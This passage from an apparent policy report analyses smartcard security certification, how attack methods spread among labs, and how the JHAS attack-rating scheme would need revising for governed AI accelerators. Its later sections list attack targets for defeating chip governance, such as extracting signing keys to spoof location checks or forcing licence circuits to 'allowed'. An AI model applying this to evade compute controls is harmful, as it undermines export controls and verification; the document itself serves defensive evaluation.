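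BSI (2025) issued another certificate for four older versions of the TPM software that appear in Roche's list, again at AVA_VAN.4. Unlike the certificate for the corrected software, the new one includes no claim of conformity with a protection profile, the standard set of requirements for a type of product. Using product-specific requirements instead could let Infineon exclude a vulnerable function or attach conditions to its use, although Infineon may have had another reason for the change.

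The consequences were still emerging a year after publication. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2025-01* (2025) concerns a login device that the company had patched in October 2024. In July 2025, BSI told Swissbit that an attacker could recover the attestation key, which online services use to check that a device is genuine, from an unpatched device. The patch had stopped the leak in new devices, but they still used the same key, so a service could no longer distinguish a genuine device, patched or not, from a forgery.

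### How the EUCC handles a newly discovered flaw

The older German certificates make the vendor mostly responsible for keeping them current. Certificate holders must immediately tell BSI about any vulnerabilities they or others find. BSI recommends regular reassessment, for example every year, when other evaluations rely on the result. It also limits how long each certificate is valid so that nobody can rely on it indefinitely.

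The EUCC's process is more formal. Under the Commission's 2024 regulation, a certificate holder must have procedures for receiving and handling vulnerability reports. If it learns of a possible flaw, it must analyse the impact, including the attack potential. If the flaw is likely to affect the product's conformity, the holder must send its analysis to the certification body and propose a remedy. The certification body reviews the case and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

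The regulation's fourth annex, which Lexaris reproduces online, provides other ways besides reassessment to keep a certificate current. A laboratory can evaluate how a change affects the product's security. The vendor can also apply a patch under a procedure the laboratory assessed beforehand, if the original certification included one. Such a procedure could shorten the wait for a corrected TPM, but it does not help with a passport whose software nobody can update.

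The vendor's analysis is an obvious weak point. The vendor knows the product best, but it has a strong reason to conclude that an attack takes 31 points of effort instead of 30. The certification body can check the analysis and order more tests. For EUCLEAK, it would have to give those tests to one of the laboratories that had missed the flaw or find another with enough experience of the product.

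### Ten laboratories and one open device

Certification bodies also test the laboratories. In 2019 ANSSI gave the same device to all ten laboratories licensed under CSPN, a French certification scheme lighter than Common Criteria. ANSSI and the laboratories described the exercise in *Inter-CESTI*.

The device was WooKey, an encrypted USB drive that ANSSI had designed and published. The user unlocks it by inserting a smartcard and entering two PINs on a touchscreen. Each laboratory received an open version with debugging access and three reprogrammable smartcards, and a locked version with two locked cards. ANSSI's experts knew the design, so they could judge the laboratories' work and help with technical problems.

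ANSSI assigned mostly hardware attacks to laboratories that normally test software, and asked hardware laboratories to test more of the software. It wanted to know whether both kinds of laboratory had the mixed skills needed for a possible new category of certified products.

The published account covers 15 attack paths. The laboratories worked independently and in parallel, and several examined WooKey's bootloader, the program that starts the device and checks its software. Four paths concern the bootloader's resistance to faults and include voltage disturbances, electromagnetic pulses and mathematical analysis of the code. Another path led to a flaw in the core of the operating system that gave a program more privileges than it should have had. In another, a laboratory exploited a side-channel leak in the calculation that protects the platform's keys.

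This overlap does not measure how consistent the laboratories were. They had different test plans, so one laboratory's failure to report a flaw may only mean that ANSSI had not asked it to look there. The account also leaves out some tests and favours paths that complement each other, which hides duplicate results. To measure consistency, ANSSI would have to give each laboratory the same plan and amount of time, then compare the flaws they found and the points they awarded.

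The exercise provides even less evidence about invasive attacks. ANSSI excluded lasers, focused ion beams and any attack that required stripping a chip, because they were too difficult for CSPN. It also excluded the parts of the smartcards that already had Common Criteria certificates. The exercise shows that an authority can run a realistic joint test and publish much of the result, but not that ten laboratories would agree on an AVA_VAN.5 rating.

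### Why public failures give no failure rate

The sec-certs project has made it easier to study certificates in bulk. Its developers, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2024), automatically matched certified products with entries in the US government's vulnerability database. They also looked for security requirements associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. *Chain of Trust* (2024), by Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, mapped the references among 5,394 certificates and found about a dozen components on which at least a tenth of all the certified products depended.

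This helps authorities find the products affected by a newly discovered flaw, but it cannot show how many certified chips are insecure. A vulnerability enters the database only once it is public, and sometimes after a delay. Roche requested an identification number for EUCLEAK a week before publication and was still waiting for it when his paper appeared.

The number of public breaks depends on how often outsiders look as well as on how many chips are weak. If there are $N$ certified chips, a share $f$ of them has a serious flaw, and outsiders find and publish each flaw with probability $q$, the expected number of public breaks is

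$$B = Nfq$$

Suppose there are 1,000 chips and five public breaks. Either 1% of the chips could be flawed, with outsiders publishing half of the flaws, or half the chips could be flawed, with outsiders publishing only 1% of the flaws. These numbers are invented, but no public source gives a reliable value for either the share of chips that are flawed ($f$) or the share of flaws that outsiders publish ($q$).

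Invasive attacks are probably much less likely to be published than side-channel attacks. EUCLEAK took one main researcher and equipment worth about €10,000, while Tarnovsky needed a focused ion beam and skills that few people have. The shortage of public invasive breaks may therefore mean that certified chips resist such attacks well, or only that few people who can carry them out want to publish.

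Some of the researchers who publish attacks are not complete outsiders. Victor Lomné, who wrote ANSSI's 2016 tutorial on smartcard certification, was one of the researchers behind the Titan attack and helped Roche with EUCLEAK. NinjaLab attacked the chips without the vendors' confidential documents, but its researchers knew unusually well how evaluators work. Researchers without that background might find far fewer flaws, even in equally weak chips.

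Evaluation also has successes that the public never sees. If a laboratory breaks a prototype and the vendor repairs it before certification, neither normally has a reason to publish the attack. A laboratory could have caught dozens of serious flaws for every one it missed, and only the missed one would be public. Laboratories and certification bodies could reveal some of these successes by publishing how many evaluations led to a redesign, without naming the products or describing the attacks.

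Those numbers would still omit flaws that nobody had found. Certification bodies could estimate the share of flaws that go undetected by giving laboratories chips with known weaknesses and counting how many they find. Japan's certification body has already helped develop sample smartcards for testing laboratories, so some of the materials for such a test already exist. Results for a few artificial flaws would not transfer exactly to commercial chips, but they would provide a miss rate that does not depend on which outsiders choose to look for flaws.

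## How invasive techniques spread, and whether restriction slows them

Keeping an attack method inside JHAS protects chips only until outsiders learn it some other way or work it out themselves. No authority publishes a record of how methods spread between organisations, so anyone studying the question has to rely on equipment lists, laboratory rules, research papers, careers and court cases. Most of this evidence shows only that a method could have spread by a certain route, and very little shows that a particular method did.

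### What the equipment lists record

The rating guide classes attack tools as standard, specialised or bespoke, so its successive editions roughly show how its writers' views of which machines an attacker could get changed over time. The first column below comes from examples in Common Criteria's 2006 laboratory requirements, and the second from Common Criteria's 2013 guide. The last column covers the Joint Interpretation Library's 2020 guide, its 2024 edition and ENISA's 2025 version, which all use the same classes and price limits.

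| Tool | 2006 | 2013 | 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused ion beam | Bespoke | Bespoke | Low-end specialised, high-end bespoke |
| Scanning electron microscope | Bespoke | Bespoke | Low-end specialised, high-end bespoke |
| Atomic force microscope | Bespoke | Bespoke | Bespoke |
| Electron-beam tester | Bespoke | Bespoke | Not listed |
| Emission microscope | Not listed | Not listed | Low-end specialised, high-end bespoke |
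| Chip reverse-engineering workstation | Not listed | Not listed | Bespoke |
| Probing workstation | Specialised | Specialised | Specialised |
| Laser equipment | From standard to bespoke | Specialised | High-end workstation specialised |
| Oscilloscope | Analogue standard, digital specialised | Analogue standard, high-end digital specialised | Low-end standard, high-end specialised |
| Electromagnetic fault injection | Not listed | Not listed | Specialised |
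| Electrical glitching workstation | Not listed | Not listed | Standard |
| Price limits between classes | None | None | €10,000 and €200,000 |

The clearest change is that cheaper focused ion beams and scanning electron microscopes moved from bespoke to specialised equipment at some point between May 2013 and June 2020. An attack that needs such a machine and nothing more expensive therefore scores four points lower. The hypothetical attack on a shielded chip, which scored 33 points while it was new, would score 29 with a low-end ion beam, and the chip would fail AVA_VAN.5 even before the attack matured. The reduction does not apply to an attack that needs clearly different specialised test benches for separate steps, which still counts as bespoke.

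The price limits were also new. In 2013 the guide described specialised tools as the kind of expensive equipment that universities own. By 2020 it relied mainly on purchase price, using the refurbished price for refurbished machines. Neither limit has changed since.

The tables are limited evidence of price and availability, because a group of industry experts compiled them and the guides contain no sales figures. The 2013 list did not separate cheap ion beams from expensive ones, so the cheap ones may have been just as available then, and the later change may only have corrected the classification. Prices may also have changed since 2020, even though the tables have not.

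The wording around the tables is better evidence of wider access, because some definite statements became weaker. The 2013 guide says that manufacturers knew who had bought the most advanced tools and where the tools were. From 2020, the guide says only that manufacturers "usually have information" about the market and where to obtain such equipment. Both versions say that manufacturers control most of the second-hand market, which suggests that a stranger might have trouble buying an old machine discreetly.

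However, a stranger could rent such a machine. Under the 2013 guide, evaluators had to give a rented machine the same score as a purchased one. Under the guides issued since 2020, they may reconsider a bespoke classification if an attacker could rent the machine for the job. The 2013 guide also stated that only a few people with very long experience could use these tools efficiently. The later guides add that an attacker can hire the operator along with the machine.

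Together, these changes are moderately strong evidence that the guide came to treat expensive equipment as less of a barrier. They provide no evidence about whether restricted attack methods had spread.

### What a licensed laboratory must be able to do

Licensing spreads attack skills by design, because an authority cannot approve a laboratory that can't attack chips. Under the Common Criteria requirements of 2006, evaluators must be able to carry out physical attacks, which involve removing a chip's layers by grinding, etching or laser, attaching contact pads to the exposed wires, and cutting or adding connections. Reverse engineering means photographing the chip layer by layer and combining the images to work out what each part does.

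ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) sets stricter requirements for evaluation laboratories (ITSEFs) than earlier rules did. It adds attacks with several lasers and "template attacks", in which the attacker first builds a statistical profile of a similar chip. Evaluators also need enough probability theory to judge a random number generator. The laboratory must now own most of its tools, whereas in 2006 it needed only unrestricted access to them.

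In 2006 the rules required evaluators to understand standard and specialised tools and how to use them. Evaluators must now be able to operate these tools, "as appropriate", but may rely on trained operators for bespoke machines. Low-end ion beams are now classed as specialised, so laboratories may increasingly need evaluators who can run one themselves. Those evaluators will have a scarce skill that they can take to another employer.

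The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart cards and similar devices* (2020) explains how a certification body checks an applicant:

1. The company assesses itself against the requirements in writing, and the certification body may interview it.
2. The certification body's experts visit the site, inspect the equipment and can challenge the staff on the different classes of attack.
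3. The company carries out a pilot evaluation under the scheme's rules and receives its licence if the pilot succeeds.

For the site visit, the experts use the current version of the restricted catalogue, which the document's bibliography attributes to JHAS. They could therefore ask an applicant questions based on a catalogue it has never seen.

ENISA's version instead requires laboratories to be able to perform the attacks in the public guide. It also states that the guide describes many attack scenarios with their scores, but the guide contains no scored scenarios. This statement is probably left over from the Joint Interpretation Library's text, which used almost the same sentence to describe the public guide and the restricted catalogue together. If certification bodies applied ENISA's text literally, they could license a laboratory that knew only outlines of the attacks.

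The requirements are strong evidence that licensing creates teams with invasive skills, but not in every licensed laboratory. A laboratory that evaluates only finished cards does not need bespoke failure-analysis equipment, because the chip's own evaluation already covers physical attacks.

### People, papers and hired machines

When evaluators change jobs, they take what they remember of the restricted catalogue with them. A non-disclosure agreement can stop them from passing on a document but can hardly stop them from recognising a promising attack on a similar chip.

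No public dataset seems to track evaluators as they move between laboratories, vendors and government agencies, so the evidence consists of individual cases. Victor Lomné moved from ANSSI to NinjaLab, where he attacked certified chips. Christopher Tarnovsky worked for the pay-TV security company NDS before his 2010 attack on an Infineon chip. Japan's certification body sent people to train at European laboratories, the only one of these cases that documents a deliberate transfer of skills.

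Authorship gives similar hints. For example, the paper by Azouaoui and colleagues has academic, industry and government authors. Tracking the employers that authors list in hardware-security conference papers over twenty years would give better data on how often experts move. It would still miss experts who never publish, and it could not show whether anyone took a restricted method to a new job.

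For older invasive methods, the published literature is much stronger evidence. An annex to the 2006 Common Criteria requirements refers evaluators to open sources on physical modification and reverse engineering. These include two textbooks on failure analysis, an article on making tiny structures with focused ion beams, and two papers on tamper resistance that Markus Kuhn wrote with Ross Anderson and Oliver Kömmerling. All date from 1993 to 1999, so anyone with access to a university library could learn the basic techniques years before the laboratory requirements appeared.

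The spread of later techniques is harder to trace because the Joint Interpretation Library's 2020 requirements cite no academic papers and refer to the restricted catalogue for details of attacks. The newest methods may no longer appear in the open literature, or repeating references may have seemed unnecessary once there was a catalogue. Only people with access to the catalogue can settle this, by comparing it with published papers.

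The rating guide assumes that an expert can turn a new paper into a working attack. If so, skilled outsiders can learn some attacks from ordinary publications, and restriction within JHAS can delay the spread of only those methods that nobody has published independently.

The JHAS rating method has spread beyond smartcards. PSA Certified (2020) cited the 2013 rating guide in a non-confidential catalogue of attacks whose first version dates from September 2019. GlobalPlatform (2026) describes a working group on software attacks that adopted the method. Both organisations relied on the public guide, so neither case is evidence that invasive methods leaked.

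Techniques can also spread through failure-analysis companies, which examine faulty chips for manufacturers. The Joint Interpretation Library lets laboratories use these companies' machines if an evaluator supervises the work and the certification body approves the arrangement in advance. These precautions reduce the risk, but the operator still sees where the beam cuts and may be able to guess why. The rules are fairly good evidence that restricted work sometimes takes place in front of outsiders, but not that any of them misused what they saw.

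By contrast, a laboratory may subcontract work only to another licensed laboratory. The two rules are consistent in principle, because a machine operator needs to know much less than a subcontractor who designs part of the attack. But a good operator may learn a lot over many visits.

Companies that sell test benches can spread a technique without any leak. A bench combines the hardware and software for an attack in one product, and its manual explains which settings to change. If a product reduces the required skill from expert to proficient in both phases, the attack's score falls by five points.

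This route matters more for fault injection and side-channel attacks than for invasive ones, because an ion beam operator always counts as an expert under the guide. A manufacturer could still reduce the skill needed by automating the machine, and the guide's assumption would then need revising.

### The pay-TV dispute

A long legal dispute shows how hard it is to prove that a private laboratory leaked an attack. NDS, which News Corporation controlled, made pay-TV cards and had a laboratory in Haifa, Israel, that reverse-engineered competitors' cards. Canal+ sued NDS in California in 2002, alleging that the laboratory had extracted the software from Canal+'s card and that NDS had then arranged for pirates to get it through a website. NDS denied this.

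Canal+ dropped the case before trial, after News Corporation agreed to buy an Italian pay-TV company from Canal+'s parent, Vivendi. No court decided whether the software had come from NDS.

The American satellite broadcaster EchoStar brought a similar case, which went before a jury in 2008. EchoStar alleged that NDS had broken its network's card and that Tarnovsky, then working for NDS, had helped to spread the method online. NDS acknowledged reverse-engineering rivals' cards but denied helping pirates, and Tarnovsky denied publishing the method. The jury rejected most of EchoStar's claims. It found NDS liable on a few narrow points and awarded about $1,500 in damages, far less than EchoStar had sought.

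The dispute is good evidence that a private company could build advanced attack capability without a licence or access to JHAS, but weak evidence that the company's laboratory leaked its methods. One court never ruled on that allegation, and the jury in the other case largely rejected it. The small award against NDS does not confirm EchoStar's account of a campaign to spread piracy.

EchoStar had sworn testimony and internal company documents but could not persuade a jury of its main claims. A leak from JHAS would probably be at least as hard to trace, since many organisations know each method and an outsider might have discovered it independently. The absence of a proven leak from JHAS is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

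The comparison with JHAS has limits. NDS had a commercial interest in the security of rival cards, and no certification body oversaw its laboratory work. A licensed laboratory that leaked a method could lose its authorisation and, with it, most of its evaluation business. However, JHAS also brings competing vendors together, and authorities have less control over how vendors' employees use the methods than over how licensed laboratories use them.

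### Whether skill or secrecy limits attackers

Some people argue that scarce skills and machines hold attackers back more than keeping documents secret does. The official laboratory requirements and rating guide support this view, since both stress how long it takes to gain the necessary experience.

However, the contributors to these texts have an interest in presenting the work as difficult. Vendors' chips score higher if operating an ion beam counts as expert work, and established laboratories benefit from strict entry requirements. The contributors may well be right, but their statements need independent support.

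Anderson criticises the industry's secrecy but agrees that skilled reverse engineers are scarcer than ion-beam equipment. The attacks by Tarnovsky and Roche also fit this view. Apparently neither had the vendor's confidential design documents, and Roche's equipment was fairly cheap, but their experience was much harder for others to acquire.

But secret documents may still be valuable to people who already have the skills. Suppose an attacker needs $L$ months to learn the trade, $I$ months to invent an attack and $A$ months to adapt it to a chip. If a catalogue entry removes the need for invention, it saves this share of the total time:

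$$\frac{I}{L+I+A}$$

If a method takes six months to invent and one month to adapt, a catalogue entry that removes the need to invent it saves six months. A beginner who needs five years of training would take 61 months instead of 67, a 9% reduction. An experienced team that needs no more training would take one month instead of seven, an 86% reduction. These figures are hypothetical, and a real entry would probably leave some of the inventing to the attacker, but the experienced team would still save a much larger share of its time on any method that takes much longer to invent than to adapt.

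The argument about scarce skills is therefore convincing when applied to beginners and ordinary thieves, but much weaker for a state laboratory or an experienced criminal team, which can use a restricted method as soon as it obtains it. Restricting documents matters most against these skilled attackers, although they are also the most capable of finding the method themselves.

An evaluator's skill depends partly on knowing which attacks have worked on other chips, and much of that knowledge comes from restricted work. If experts move freely between employers, restricting the catalogue protects only the written version of this knowledge. Restricting the experts' movement would be more effective, but it would make recruitment harder for laboratories, especially new ones.

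### How to measure the delay

Certification bodies could estimate how long restriction delays the spread of invasive methods without publishing any of them. For each method in the catalogue, they could record when JHAS first learned of it and when outsiders first used or described it. Evidence for the second date could come from papers, conference talks, incident reports and forged cards seized by police.

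The gap between these dates would show how long the group stayed ahead, but not how much of that lead was due to restriction. An attack might take outsiders five years to discover, then another two years to reproduce from a published description. In that case secrecy would have bought about five years. If they needed two years whether or not anyone had published it, secrecy would have bought nothing. The quantity of interest is

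$$D = \bar{T}_r - \bar{T}_p$$

where $\bar{T}_r$ is the average time until outsiders use a restricted method and $\bar{T}_p$ is the average time until they use a similar published one.

The comparison would be fair only if the methods were equally difficult. JHAS presumably restricts some of the hardest attacks, which would take outsiders longer even without the restriction. Researchers with access to the catalogue could reduce this problem by comparing methods that have similar identification scores and need similar equipment.

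An estimate of the group's average lead over outsiders would also have to include methods that outsiders have not yet used. If a method has stayed inside the group for eight years, its eventual lead is at least eight years, and leaving it out would make the average too short. Secret use would make the recorded lead too long, because a state that quietly breaks a chip may have had the method for years before anyone notices.

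An experiment could avoid some of these difficulties. A certification body could recruit experienced hardware specialists who had never seen the catalogue, perhaps from universities and failure-analysis companies, and divide them randomly into two groups. Both groups would attack the same test chip with the same equipment, but only one would receive the relevant catalogue entry. Participants would have to agree to confidentiality, and the body might choose an older method to limit the damage from a leak.

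ANSSI's exercise with ten laboratories excluded invasive attacks, but it shows that an authority can organise joint testing on this scale. Even a few teams in each group would provide a better estimate than anything now public. If teams with the entry finished in three weeks and those without it took six months, publishing it would save a skilled attacker about five months. If both groups took about the same time, keeping the entry secret would do very little to protect chips.

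Authorities could look for leaks by giving each organisation a copy of the catalogue with small, harmless differences, such as the order of two interchangeable steps. If the details of one organisation's version later appeared in a criminal's instructions, investigators would have a lead on where the method came from. Finding no such details would prove less, because a careful attacker could rewrite the instructions and a former evaluator might never have needed a copy.

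## What would have to change to rate attacks on governed AI chips

JHAS designed its scoring for small, cheap chips that hold keys. An AI accelerator, the processor that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models, is much larger and can cost as much as a car. A government that wanted to remove the governance functions from such chips could assign a national laboratory to the job and would usually want to unlock thousands of them.

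### The main proposals

Two American think tanks published early designs for governed chips in January 2024. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp and colleagues at RAND described "offline licensing", in which a chip that has used up its allowance needs a signed licence to keep working. They also described chips that exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so that a buyer could not combine many small purchases into one large cluster. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a security module on each chip to check that the chip had a valid licence and up-to-date firmware, the low-level software that controls it.

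The more ambitious *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and putting both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could verify or limit the computing power used to train a model, or help two parties evaluate a model without revealing confidential data to each other. The power to change its rules could rest with the chip's owner, a quorum of states or someone in between. According to the proposal, all sides can trust the device only if its design is open source and it resists tampering even by states.

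*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator. Each block would generate a random number and let its part of the chip run only after receiving a signed licence containing that number. An owner could not reuse an old licence, and disabling one block would leave the others working.

Nobody has shown that a governed AI chip can withstand attack by a state laboratory. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) summarises feasibility studies that found most enforcement mechanisms are still policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that, even according to the flexible-guarantee proposals, early versions may have to compromise on security.

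### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

American legislation is much less ambitious than these designs. The Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the smuggling of AI chips, cleared a House committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, but Congress still had to pass that bill.

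The bill would have the Commerce Department require a way to track or account for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which a sponsor offered in June, allows several methods, including on-site audits, statements by trusted companies and signals between the chip and a trusted server. It does not direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. If the final law keeps these terms, a vendor could comply without adding any circuit for JHAS to rate.

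The industry's position has shifted. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). In March 2026 its trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could implement them.

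On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia originally presented the software as an optional tool for monitoring the health of a data centre's chips. It now covers more than 100,000 chips and assesses their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

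The software sends data from the customer's servers to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses attestation, a signed statement that proves the hardware's identity and configuration. Fleet Intelligence does not run this check on the older Hopper chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A dishonest customer with Hopper chips could therefore probably alter the reports without attacking the silicon.

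### What an attacker would target

A location check based on delay relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. If a trusted server sends a challenge and receives the chip's signed reply after time $t$, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d = \frac{vt}{2}$$

where $v$ is the fastest speed at which the signal could travel. In optical fibre this is about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

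This works only while the signing key stays in the chip. An owner who extracts the key can put it on a cheap computer at the approved site, and that computer will keep answering challenges after the chip has moved to another country.

Other functions would give an attacker different targets:

| Function | Likely target | What one success would give |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip's private signing key | A decoy for one chip |
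| Licence or off-switch | The circuit that checks licences, its random-number source or the public key it trusts | One unlocked chip |
| Limit on links between chips | The firmware or stored list that decides which partners the chip accepts | Little, until the attacker has altered most of a cluster |
| Signed usage report | The signing key, or the counter that measures use | False reports for one chip, and for many if the inspector accepts any genuine key |
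| Rule and firmware updates | The signing key that the vendor or authority holds | Control of every chip that trusts this key |

An off-switch may contain no secret worth stealing, because it needs only a public key to check a signed licence, and the attacker may already know that key. The attacker instead has to replace the key, make the random number repeat or force the circuit's output to "allowed". The JHAS method can rate such attacks because the rating guide already counts cutting wires and forcing internal signals as physical attacks.

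The guide is less useful for the last row of the table, because a thief might take an update key from the vendor's offices without touching a chip. ENISA cites the signing keys for field updates as an example of a critical secret, which must never leave the developer's organisation. If several states shared control of the rules, each would presumably hold part of the signing power, and an evaluation would have to cover all of their sites.

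### A scale that stops at 31 points

Suppose two attacks each take just over a month to develop and just over a month to repeat, and each needs few chips and only public information. The first needs one expert with a high-end focused ion beam in both phases, and scores 33 under the guide's points table. The second needs experts from several fields and several bespoke machines in both phases. It scores 41, with 13 points for time, 13 for expertise and 15 for equipment.

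A chip whose easiest successful attack scored 33 would get the same "High" rating as one whose easiest scored 41, because the scale's top level starts at 31. This makes sense for a bank card, since a thief who would need a month and a machine worth hundreds of thousands of euros to break it will normally try something easier. But a state laboratory might carry out both attacks, so a government could learn very little from the rating about whether either chip could resist a rival state.

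Adding a higher pass mark, say 41, would not solve the problem, though it would be the simplest change. In the second attack, 28 of the 41 points are for people and machines. A country with its own chip industry may already have both, so using them on another chip is much easier for it than those points indicate. Only the 13 points for time would still represent a real obstacle.

The scale for time also stops too early. Its highest level is "over four months", so an attack that takes five months gets the same points as one that takes four years. Five months would be a minor delay for a government programme, but after four years newer accelerators might have made the unlocked chips much less valuable. The guide bases its suggested cut-off for impractical attacks on the life of a card generation. An AI scheme would need a cut-off based on how long an accelerator stays useful, and an estimate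 in months for any attack that takes less time than that.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sets a different standard for each kind of attacker. For less capable attackers, bypassing the controls should cost more than complying. For states with their own failure-analysis laboratories, tampering only has to leave evidence that an inspector could find later. The paper compares this to the tamper-evident seals used by the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors.

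The JHAS table does not measure whether an attack leaves evidence. People who attack their own pay-TV cards do not expect an inspection, so the rating guide had little reason to cover detection. For AI chips under a treaty, evaluators could attack a batch of chips, mix them with untouched ones and ask inspectors to pick out the attacked ones. The share that inspectors missed would matter as much as the attack score.

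This standard is much weaker for export controls. If a smuggler has moved a chip to a country that refuses inspections, nobody will check it for broken seals. The chip then has to resist the attack physically, or the seller has to notice from missing reports that it has disappeared. The Huizenga text would allow a rule requiring reports when a chip is tampered with, or when a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. Such a report might lead the government to block the buyer's later orders, but the chips already smuggled would keep working.

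States could also interfere with chips before anyone buys them. The same taxonomy describes a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging as a more serious threat than physical attacks on finished chips, because it would affect a whole production run. JHAS scores only the effort of attacking a finished device, so site visits would have to cover this threat by assessing security against hostile intelligence services as well as thieves.

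### What 500 accelerators would cost

For a production run of one million chips, the formulas in the Joint Interpretation Library's guide for when an attack needs too many samples to be practical give

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1+6^2} \approx 27{,}027 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1+6^3} \approx 4{,}608$$

for identification and exploitation, since the base-10 logarithm of a million is 6. Both numbers are above the guide's fixed limits, so the limits apply instead. An attack would therefore count as not practical if it needed 2,000 chips to develop or 500 to repeat. The same fixed limits apply to any run of more than about 55,000 chips.

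Buying 500 smartcards at €2 each would cost €1,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in March 2024 that a Blackwell accelerator would cost between $30,000 and $40,000, so 500 would cost $15 million to $20 million, and 2,000 would cost $60 million to $80 million. Prices have probably changed since then, and smuggled chips may carry a large premium.

These sums would deter most criminals but not a large state. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion by selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. The 500 accelerators would cost less than 1% of that revenue, and the 2,000 would cost between 2.5% and 3.3%. Even at $100,000 each, 500 would cost $50 million, or about 2%.

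Whether a state would spend the money depends on what the attack produces. If destroying 500 chips revealed a key that unlocked every other chip, $20 million would be a bargain. Under the guide, the attack would still count as not practical and the chip would pass. But if the attacker had to destroy 500 chips for each one it unlocked, no sensible government would do it to get more computing power. Even losing one chip for every chip unlocked would double the purchase cost, yet an attack earns no points under the guide for using fewer than ten samples.

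A rule for AI chips would therefore need separate limits for developing an attack and for repeating it. The first should be a sum of money that the assumed attacker could not or would not spend. For the second, evaluators should report the average number of chips lost for each chip that ends up working without restrictions.

### When one broken chip matters

O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's attack-expert group, raised a related problem in May 2026. In his slides, he calls the JHAS method "very Smartcard-focused" and says people apply it to products it was never meant for because few other accepted methods exist. Smartcards often share secret keys, whereas many larger chips have their own identity and key. Breaking one of these chips compromises only that device, so the catastrophic case is an attack that someone can scale up to many devices.

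The rating guide already gives lower ratings to chips that share a master key. But when every chip has its own key, the guide's table hardly distinguishes between an attacker who wants one chip and an attacker who wants 10,000.

An attack that can be repeated in under an hour earns no points for time, while one that takes over a month earns 8. At an hour per chip, attacking 10,000 chips would keep one test bench busy around the clock for about 14 months. At a month per chip, 100 benches would need more than eight years. The eight-point difference does not reflect that the faster attack could unlock a large data centre while the slower one probably could not.

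A more useful measure would be the cost of each working chip:

$$K = \frac{F}{N} + \frac{P+c}{y}$$

Here $F$ is the cost of developing the attack, $N$ the number of unlocked chips the attacker obtains, $P$ the price of a chip, $c$ the laboratory cost of each attempt and $y$ the share of chips that survive. Suppose development costs $50 million, the attacker wants 10,000 unlocked chips, and the price of a chip is $35,000. If each attempt costs $5,000 and half the chips survive, each unlocked chip costs the attacker $85,000. If each attempt costs $100 and 95% survive, that cost falls to about $42,000. These inputs are hypothetical except for the chip price, which is the middle of Huang's range.

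The first attack more than doubles the price of computing power, while the second adds only about 20%. A government could compare these figures with the cost of complying with the rules, renting computers abroad or buying a domestic chip. The Huizenga text would require the Commerce Department to report a similar figure, the expected cost of tampering with chips or getting around their security mechanisms "at-scale", within two years of the law's enactment and then annually for three years. The laboratory work behind a JHAS score could supply some of the inputs for that figure, though the score itself would not provide it.

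One compromised chip can still matter a great deal in some situations. If an inspector accepts a signature from any genuine chip without checking which one signed, a single stolen key could support any number of false reports. If a chip holds another country's confidential model during a joint evaluation, the attacker may need to read it only once. An attacker may also take one chip apart to read its firmware, find a programming error and exploit it on every other chip through software.

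That last route is the most worrying for a large fleet. O'Donoghue notes that for connected devices, remote attacks are usually of much greater interest than physical ones. One attack he describes, on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone processor, combined four vulnerabilities. Each scored only 6 to 8 points for identification, and he says the JHAS method does not really consider attacks that combine several such vulnerabilities.

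The guide tells evaluators to rate the whole attack path. Suppose one expert with standard equipment takes over a month to develop a similar attack on an AI chip, and a proficient person can then run it in under an hour. The attack would score 11 points for identification and 4 for exploitation. The chip would clearly fail, so the rating would reflect the danger. It is harder to find such errors in an accelerator's large and changing software, especially within the guide's three person-months. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new factor in how long this search takes. If agents make the search much faster, evaluators will have to revise their time estimates more often than they do for physical attacks.

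### Package, size and updates

An accelerator is physically harder to attack than a smartcard in several ways. The main piece of silicon in Nvidia's H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, more than 30 times the area of the largest typical smartcard chip, and its wires are much finer than a smartcard's. Manufacturers mount it face down beside stacks of memory, so an attacker usually has to reach the circuits through the back of the silicon. The chip draws up to 700 watts, so an attacker probing it at full speed must also keep it cool.

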